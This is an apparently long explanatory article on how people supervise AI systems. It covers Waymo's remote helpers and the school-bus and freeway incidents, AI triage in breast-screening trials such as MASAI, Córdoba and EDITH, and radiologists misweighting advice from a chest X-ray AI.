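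The evidence also covers only Waymo. Cruise, a driverless taxi firm that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, but it didn't publish adequate mileage figures, so nobody can calculate its crash rate. It stopped driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system can't keep track of a large expansion. Companies with poor results have little reason to volunteer their mileage.

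More traffic could also offset some of the safety benefit. Waymo argues that its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%, but this arithmetic is wrong. The effect depends on what passengers would have done otherwise. A taxi with 18% of the human rate of injury crashes could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a taxi ride that replaces a walk or a train journey adds a car to the road without replacing any human driving, so it can add crashes even if total traffic rises by far less than 80%.

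### How the remote helpers work

Like Tesla's figures, these crash rates measure supervised performance, so they include the good and bad effects of the remote helpers' actions. They are weaker evidence of how safe the service would be if the same number of helpers assisted many more cars.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that helpers don't continuously monitor the cars. The software sends a request for specific information, a person answers, and the software can use or reject the answer. The car does its own steering and braking throughout. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that they had never done so outside training.

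In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The total includes a specialist team, based entirely in the United States, that deals with collisions and the emergency services.

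Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). But the staffing figures limit how much help Waymo's staff could have given. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so 70 people working without a pause could have spent an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride. The real figure is probably much lower, because cars would often have to wait a long time for help if the staff were always busy.

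Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. That is true of their marketing, but it has little bearing on the crash record, which already reflects any help the cars received. The secrecy is a bigger problem for estimating *g*, the harm when a person has to step in, because that requires knowing how often cars request help and how often a crash follows. Federal crash reports don't even distinguish between remote driving and remote advice.

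The office also worries about delays. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an American helper, and about 250 milliseconds if the helper is abroad. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's helpers don't drive the cars. A car moving at 35 mph covers about 8 metres while a message travels to the Philippines and back, but the delay adds no distance if the car has already stopped. The time a helper takes to look at the scene and decide matters more than the time the message takes to travel.

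Its concern about driving licences is more persuasive. Waymo requires its overseas agents to hold a local licence but not an American one. Someone who has never driven in the United States may not know all the rules needed to answer a question, such as the duty to stop for a school bus.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were out. Every American state requires drivers to stop in these circumstances. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed:

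1. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent its remote helpers a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind followed it.

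Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus illegally had human drivers, so a comparison with the average driver on that street would favour Waymo. But Waymo's car had correctly stopped, and it drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer. It would have been safer without a helper, provided that it waited for the bus to leave.

Markey's office considers the incident a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Any safeguard of this kind is weakest when a helper gives a wrong answer to the car's own question. The software can reject advice that conflicts with something it has high confidence in, such as a suggestion to drive into a wall. But it requests help when its confidence is low, so it often has little basis for rejecting the answer.

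Software could still weigh an answer without simply obeying it. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer this question correctly 95% of the time. If the agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still:

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

A car that used both sources of information would wait, because waiting would delay it by a minute and driving on could kill a child. It could also ask a second person. If two agents both said "No" and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 2%. But they might misread the same image in the same way, and every second opinion adds to the staff's work.

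The agent was in Michigan, so the incident doesn't support the complaints about overseas staff. The NTSB hasn't determined why the agent got it wrong or the probable cause of the violation.

### The recall and what came after it

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to the cars' own software, not to remote helpers. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on.

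Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to this fault and no collisions. It began installing a fix on November 5, 2025, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17. Few car makers could repair a whole fleet in 12 days. Waymo could because it controls its cars' software centrally, but that control had also allowed a single software change to introduce the same dangerous fault in thousands of cars.

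The fix didn't end the violations. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district says Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year by December 1, two weeks after the update. Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, the company pointed to its overall safety record.

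Waymo's refusal is defensible if judged by total harm. Its passengers might otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often and, on East Oltorf Street, passed the bus without even stopping. But the district was asking Waymo to pause for a few hours a day until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The pause would have preserved most of the service's benefits, and nobody could tell from the crash statistics whether the fault was fixed, because no violation had yet led to a collision.

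Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on March 25, 2026. On November 9, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

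The query will also look for the causes of the later incidents. If the agents' mistakes caused some of them, Waymo would have to change how it trains its agents, how it words the questions, or what the car does with an answer, as well as how the software recognises buses.

### Cars that don't ask

Remote help works only if the software detects that it needs help. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over a fault that, according to NHTSA, could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

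CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame in November. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there were no collisions.

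A person in the driver's seat might have seen the cones and braked. Tesla's arrangement has an advantage only in this kind of failure, if the driver is awake and paying attention. Waymo has in effect accepted this by continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

Keeping cars off roads they handle badly also reduces *q*, the share of situations that need a person. Waymo did something similar in May, when it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. This is crude, but it works even when the software can't recognise the danger. Neither crash comparison includes freeways, so they aren't evidence for or against the freeway ban.

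### When many cars need help at once

CBS News also mentions that Waymo's cars shut down in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. These events show that many cars can get into difficulty at the same time. A power cut turns off traffic lights across entire districts, and a fireworks display fills nearby streets with people and closes some of them to cars. The events don't prove that Waymo had too few helpers, since cars can get stuck for other reasons.

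An invented example shows how this problem differs from occasional requests. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That is 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 25 agents busy. If the requests are unrelated, the number of busy agents will nearly always stay between 15 and 35, and a staff of 70 will practically never all be busy at once.

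If something makes every car request help ten times as often, the company needs 250 agents to keep up. Suppose it still has only 70, and each car drives for six minutes between getting help and needing it again. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute. Once the queue stabilizes, about 840 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 2,090 are waiting, for an average of 15 minutes each. More than two thirds of the fleet is stopped, and some of those cars are blocking traffic.

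Even a blackout in one city can create heavy demand for agents. If 800 of the 3,000 cars are in that city and each sends a request every three minutes, they alone need 133 agents. If all the cities share one queue, a blackout in San Francisco will also delay passengers in Phoenix.

Better software could make waits during a power cut longer. Suppose that, on an ordinary day, each car requests help only once every ten hours. Two or three agents would then be busy on average, and a company might reasonably keep ten on duty. If a power cut still made every car request help after six minutes of driving, the average wait would be about two hours and 24 minutes. The AI would be more reliable and the agents as attentive as before, but there would be too few agents because they are so rarely needed on ordinary days. The company can avoid this by staffing for bad days, which is expensive, or by ensuring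 that software improvements also reduce requests during power cuts.

Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At the February ratio, a fleet that size would have about 470 agents on duty, while the tenfold surge would require nearly 1,700. But if the new cars are spread over more cities, a power cut in one city would affect a smaller share of the fleet, and agents who normally help cars elsewhere could switch to helping cars there.

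### Blocked streets and emergency crews

A stranded taxi does little harm on a quiet street but may do a great deal in front of a fire station. The crash comparisons capture only part of this harm. Waymo counts a crash when another driver runs into one of its stopped cars. It doesn't count a crash in which a driver swerves around the stopped car and hits someone else, because nothing touched the Waymo, and it doesn't count delays to ambulances.

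The recorded benefits are large enough that occasionally blocked streets are unlikely to cancel them. By its own figures, Waymo avoided 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 271 million miles, or about one every 5 million miles. In February 2026 it was driving four million miles a week. At that rate, blocked streets would have to lead to a serious injury or death about every nine days to cancel this benefit, and harm that frequent would be hard to miss.

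Disasters are a better reason for concern. A major earthquake could knock out traffic lights and mobile networks together, leaving taxis stopped on streets that fire engines need. Prompting the cars to creep forward at 2 mph wouldn't help, because that requires a working connection and an agent with time to do it. A good crash record on ordinary days is no evidence that the cars would get out of the way. A city could test this by asking Waymo to disconnect a few dozen cars in a drill and counting how many clear the road without help.

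## AI that decides which mammograms need two readers

A radiologist can take minutes over a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and can ask a colleague if unsure, whereas a Tesla driver may have a second to act. Breast screening therefore suits triage, in which AI decides which mammograms need two readers. It also suits experiments, and researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Random assignment avoids a problem with Tesla's figures, which may reflect careful owners and easy roads rather than the software.

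### Two readers for every image

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every examination. In Norway, each scores the images from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus meeting on whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader catches some of what the first misses, but both spend most of their time looking at healthy breasts, because fewer than one in 100 women who attend have cancer.

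The Swedish trial, MASAI, ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 generally went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. Radiologists in both groups could still refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

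For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were instructed to turn the marks on only after reading the images themselves, which gives some protection against automation bias. They were also instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the program's alarm was obviously false.

Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten lost their second reader. Norwegian data suggest why this causes so few cancers to be missed. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran Transpara on 117,709 examinations that pairs of radiologists had read years earlier. Of the 737 cancers those radiologists had found, 642 scored 10 and would have kept both readers. The paper reports how the radiologists had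 judged 58 of the other 95, and in 23 of those only one of the two had seen anything suspicious. If that proportion holds for all 95, and a lone reader catches half of the cancers on which a pair would disagree, removing the second reader would miss about 19 cancers, or 2.6% of the 737. To make up for that, the program has to help radiologists find only a few more cancers elsewhere.

### More cancers from fewer readings

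In the Swedish trial, it appears to have done much more.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

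Sensitivity is the share of cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up that screening had caught. It was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers from 44% fewer readings and raised only seven more false alarms.

The increase had been 20% among the first 80,000 women, so it must have been larger among the rest. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the program and coming to trust it. If radiologists also grew more complacent over those 20 months, the gains outweighed any harm from it.

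Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40), which went against the trend. The difference may well be due to chance, but these cancers can look subtle on a mammogram and are more often found between screenings, so a real weakness in detecting them would matter.

### Why "12% fewer" goes too far

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. They tend to be aggressive, and their number is the trial's best measure of what screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers on this basis.

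The trial was designed to test only whether AI makes the interval cancer rate unacceptably worse. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) counted AI-supported screening as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The program passed narrowly, since 18% is just below the 20% limit.

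The whole interval would have to lie below 1 to establish a reduction. The observed difference is 11 women out of nearly 106,000, and if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the trial a milestone but describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. For example, 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group. If this difference is real, it would matter more than the total number of interval cancers. But Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine.

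The trial's best estimate is a small fall in interval cancers, and the 20% limit is the increase it could rule out. That limit may seem generous, since it corresponds to about 19 more interval cancers in a group this size, but halving it to 10% would have required nearly four times as many women.

### Would the extra cancers have done any harm?

Higher sensitivity can harm some women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding one leads to treatment that does only harm. Doctors call this overdiagnosis.

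With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Interval cancers would have fallen much further if most of the 76 would otherwise have surfaced in that time. The AI group ended up with 65 more known cancers than the control group, although random assignment should have given the two groups nearly equal numbers. Chance would produce such a gap only about one time in fifty. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably either slow-growing and found years early, or would never have caused harm.

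The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In 2023, when only the trial's early results were out, Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, quoted by Springer Medicine, asked whether such cases were overdiagnosis. The full results are somewhat reassuring, because the number of low-grade ductal cancers in situ didn't rise and just over half of the additional ones were high-grade. Radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the lowest grade, and the number of tumours larger than 20 mm was almost the same in both groups.

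The next round of screening could help show whether AI detected cancers earlier or mostly found harmless ones. Earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the women screened with AI, while finding harmless ones would hardly reduce that number. Until somebody reports those results, nobody can say how much of the 29% increase benefits patients.

### The trial tested a team

MASAI measured supervised performance, because Transpara never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. Radiologists often disagreed with it. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it placed in the extra-high-risk group, although they were told to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. If the program had recalled everyone with a score of 10, it would have recalled 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists did.

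The program also affected how radiologists read. Hernström and colleagues showed them the scores partly to bias them, hoping that a low score would discourage false alarms and a high one would make them look more closely. The AI group therefore had fewer readers, visible scores and marked images at the same time, and the trial can't show which of these changes accounted for the extra cancers detected.

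Whether such a program outperforms radiologists on its own depends on which of their readings it is compared with. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on images from reader studies. But AI did only about as well as radiologists when it was compared with the decisions they had made in ordinary screening.

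The best evidence for replacing one of two readers with AI comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI and radiologists read the same examinations. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results counted as non-inferior. Because AI alone roughly matched two radiologists at finding cancer, it is a strong candidate to replace one of them, but whether it could replace both is harder to answer.

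### Removing the last reader

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* describes a trial in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, used two methods to screen the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara classified examinations with the lowest scores, 1 to 7, as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

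The AI method needed 63.6% fewer readings than ordinary double reading and found 228 cancers, compared with 198. It also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, an increase too large for its recall rate to count as non-inferior. Ordinary double reading found 24 cancers that the AI method missed, including 11 in the 19,917 examinations that no radiologist would have seen under the AI method.

The net gain of 30 detected cancers came from the images that radiologists read with AI support. A programme could keep that gain and also have somebody read the low-risk images, which might find up to 11 more. Removing the last reader saves time, but it can only reduce the number of cancers found.

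A lone radiologist would have to read about 1,800 of those low-risk examinations to find one cancer, even if they caught all 11. At two and a half minutes each, about the reading time in one study that *ESR Essentials* cites, that is 75 hours per cancer, though radiologists probably read faster in routine screening. Reading the low-risk images is a poor use of that time if the radiologist could do more good by performing biopsies or seeing women who have found a lump. But if the hours were cut from the budget, patients would gain nothing in return for the missed cancers.

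The last reader may also catch fewer cancers than this suggests. Someone who sees one cancer in every 1,800 images, and knows that the program has classified each image as safe, could easily become complacent.

A screening programme can choose how many mammograms go unread by radiologists. The table shows how many of the 737 cancers that radiologists found in the Norwegian examinations the programme would have missed at three cut-offs, both with the version of Transpara used in MASAI and Córdoba and with a newer one.

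| Scores that nobody reads | Examinations unread, older version | Cancers lost, older version | Examinations unread, newer version | Cancers lost, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 17% | 5 | 18% | 1 |
| 1–5 | 49% | 17 | 48% | 4 |
| 1–7 | 68% | 32 | 68% | 10 |

These trade-offs have improved quickly. In an earlier feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams*, leaving exams with scores of 1 to 5 unread cut the workload by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers. The newer version of Transpara would have missed about 0.5%.

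Larsen and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the examinations scoring 1 to 7 were free of cancer. But a program that cleared every woman in their data would have been right 99.2% of the time, so the number of cancers missed is much more informative than this percentage.

Some cancers would go undetected whether or not a radiologist read the mammogram. The older version gave scores of 1 to 7 to 61 interval cancers in the Norwegian data, which radiologists had not detected either. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers that followed three-dimensional mammography. Nineteen had low scores, and in 12 of those, radiologists could find no sign of cancer even when they reviewed the images knowing it was there.

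Removing the last reader would be justified if the program missed very few cancers that a radiologist would catch, the time saved went to patients who need it more, and radiologists read the remaining images just as well. There is some doubt about the last condition. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation in screening mammography* notes that people flag more images as abnormal when abnormal images are more common, as they are once software removes the easy ones. The rise in recalls in Córdoba fits that pattern, although the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%.

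The biggest gap is in follow-up, because the Córdoba trial couldn't measure the interval cancers that would occur if nobody read the low-risk images. Every woman also had ordinary double reading, which protected participants by finding the cancers the program missed. A randomised trial like MASAI could measure those interval cancers if one group's low-risk images went unread. Women would have to accept that possibly no person would look at their images, and in some countries the law on human oversight might not allow such a trial.

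### A different machine or a new version

The case against removing the last reader is stronger when conditions change. In Switzerland, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a different program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from three models of machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). With one threshold for all three, the program failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found using a Philips machine, but only 2 of 62 with a Siemens and 2 of 20 with a GE. With a separate threshold for each machine, it still failed to flag 8 of the 33 found with the Philips. A hospital with the Philips machine would do better not to use that program for triage.

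MASAI used one model of GE machine and one AI program. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards, and the trial did not record ethnicity. Its results are therefore good evidence for southern Sweden but weaker evidence for a clinic with different equipment and patients. Calibrating the AI locally can help. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose a threshold before the test began.

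Software updates can change results even if the machine stays the same. The newer version of Transpara raised 58 of the 737 Norwegian cancers to a score of 10 and lowered 11 others from 10, a clear improvement overall. It made no overall difference to the interval cancers, raising 23 to 10 and lowering 24 from 10. An update can therefore improve results on average and still take the second reader away from some women who need one.

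When radiologists read every image, they will eventually notice cancers that the AI scored as low risk. If nobody reads the low-risk images, the first sign of a fault could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Programmes could have radiologists read a random sample of these images, but the sample would need to be large. At the rate in the Norwegian data, 5,000 low-risk examinations contain about two cancers that radiologists would find. Suppose a programme reads that many and investigates only if it finds six or more cancers. If a fault tripled the rate, this check would still miss it almost half the time.

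Monitoring the scores themselves is cheaper and quicker. In the Swiss study, the program flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images but only 5.0% of the Philips ones, and a clinic could notice such a difference within days. Monitoring scores wouldn't reveal every fault, because a program can give the usual number of high scores to the wrong women.

### Britain's larger trial

In November 2026 Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began inviting women to a trial called EDITH. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* expects nearly 700,000 to take part at 30 sites over three years. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets out three ways of reading, which each site will use on different clinic days:

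- **Ordinary double reading:** Two specialists check each mammogram.
- **AI as second reader:** One specialist reads the images, then the AI looks for cancers that person may have missed.
- **AI triage:** One specialist reads low-risk images and two read high-risk ones. Images with a very high score always go to arbitration, in which one or more further experts decide, so a single reader can't dismiss them.

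EDITH will randomly assign one of several AI programs to each site and compare results by age, ethnicity and breast density. It should reveal far more than MASAI could about how results vary with equipment and population. But at least one specialist will read each image, so the trial won't show whether a program could safely clear women without a specialist.

The researchers will treat one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. MASAI's averages would have met both standards, with 1.4 more cancers detected and 1.5 more recalls per 1,000. Córdoba had about seven more recalls per 1,000, which would have exceeded the limit.

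EDITH's main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so it could count overdiagnosis as success. The researchers plan to count interval cancers later, along with the cancers found at each woman's next screening, which is the comparison MASAI still lacks. British women usually wait three years between screenings, so a missed cancer has longer to grow than in Sweden. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so the three-year wait also means the full results can't be ready before late 2031.

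### Too few radiologists

A shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a practical reason not to wait that long. Imperial College London puts the British shortage of clinical radiologists at 29%, or almost 2,000 people, and expects it to reach 39% by 2029. More than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, according to Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, quoted in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial*. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

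A clinic that can't find two radiologists should compare AI-supported reading with what its patients would otherwise get, which may be one reader or a long wait. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 13.8% more cancers when they used AI, and recalls did not change significantly.

But AI would save little time compared with the shortage of staff. The NHS carries out about 2.1 million breast screenings a year, which require 4.2 million readings. Cutting these by 44%, at two and a half minutes each, would save about 77,000 hours a year, or roughly 50 full-time posts. NHS England speaks of freeing up hundreds of specialists, but each would get back only a small part of the week. Fifty posts are worth having in a small specialty, but they wouldn't do much about a shortage of 2,000. Harden welcomes the trial but doubts it will be a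 quick fix.

Using AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists also makes the AI harder to stop using. A programme with only enough staff for MASAI's method would need 79% more readings as soon as it switched the software off, perhaps because of a faulty update. By then its spare radiologists might have retired or moved to other work, and those who remained might be out of practice. A hospital that can't return to double reading at short notice is less able to act on a warning that the software is missing cancers, so it should use some of the time saved to make sure it can still return.

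## Doctors who were given a more accurate AI

The AI in the Swedish screening trial helped decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Most of the AI tools that American regulators have approved for clinical decisions simply give a doctor an opinion, and the doctor decides. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, opinions from a more accurate AI did not help on average. Much less certain evidence suggests that doctors who use AI become worse at working without it.

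### What the radiologists did

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several conditions. Radiologists read the images in four ways: with no other information, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both.

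Most of the radiologists (159) assessed each patient only once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four ways, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. These repeated assessments show how a radiologist's opinion of a patient changes when the radiologist also sees the AI's opinion.

The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at another hospital assessed the same patients, and a condition counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The main outcome was the radiologist's error, measured as the distance between their probability and the specialists' verdict. If the specialists judged a condition present and a radiologist put it at 70%, the error was 0.3. The main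 results cover two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI beat 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well someone separates patients with a condition from those without it. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, they moved their own 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%. Readings with the AI took about 4% longer.

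Laziness probably doesn't explain this. In economic models of authority, people put in less effort when they can rely on a good AI, but these radiologists had the final say and spent slightly longer when they had the AI. Offering some of them a chance to win $120 for accuracy made no significant difference.

The average combines large positive and negative effects. The AI helped when it gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled out a condition.

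### Underuse and double counting

On average, more information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, because they can ignore whatever doesn't help. The radiologists must therefore have been making a mistake, and Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two.

One mistake is to give the AI's opinion too little weight (automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias). A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI still does some good and no harm. The other mistake is to treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, which counts the same evidence twice because both opinions are based on the same X-ray.

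Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI's estimate, based only on the same shadow, is 40%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will see that 40% is well above the usual 20% and, giving that evidence full weight, raise the probability to 53%.

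To separate the two mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how far the AI's opinion *should* have changed each radiologist's. They did this by finding how well the two opinions together predicted the specialists' verdict. They then fitted versions of this equation to what the radiologists did:

log-odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds without AI

Log-odds express probabilities so that separate pieces of evidence can be added together. A radiologist who updated perfectly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI added to their own reading. In the version that fitted best, radiologists treated everything the AI reported as new, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they double counted evidence they already had while giving the AI's report little weight. A version in which they only gave the AI too little weight fitted much worse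 and could not explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

The average error barely changed because a large improvement in some readings roughly cancelled smaller losses in the rest. In 25% of readings, the theory predicted that the AI would help even a radiologist who double counted, and the average error fell by 0.095. In 22%, double counting should have pushed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the other 52%, where the theory allowed either result, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by their share of readings, these changes amount to a reduction of 0.024 and an increase of 0.026.

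Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. With the estimated weights, the radiologist in the example above moves from 30% to only 38%, so underuse limits the error from double counting. Training that corrected the underuse but not the double counting would move them to 53%.

In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests instead training an AI on information the doctor doesn't already have. It might help more than a stronger AI that looks at the same image, because the doctor would have less information to double count. The economists also argue for a weaker AI, but their argument depends on keeping people alert.

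In a separate experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people give AI advice too little weight. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which ones would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

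### The doctor or the AI, but rarely both

Even where the AI helped radiologists most, the AI alone did better than radiologists using it. Where the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than it did, and they did best without seeing its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. This is a form of triage based on the AI's predicted probability.

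The share of cases that should go to a radiologist depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a miss costs society less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per reading. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, dividing the cases in the most accurate way would result in fewer costly mistakes and save $4.90 per patient.

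Alternatively, radiologists could record their opinions without seeing the AI's, and software could combine the two. An ideal combination would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. But radiologists who knew about the software might exaggerate their opinions to influence the result.

The specialists' verdict is only an opinion, so if the AI spotted a real abnormality that most of the five missed, it counted as the AI's mistake. The results are similar when the researchers define the verdict in other ways, including using only the cases where the specialists clearly agreed. A more serious limit is that the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand and worked with it briefly. After a year, they might have learned when to trust it.

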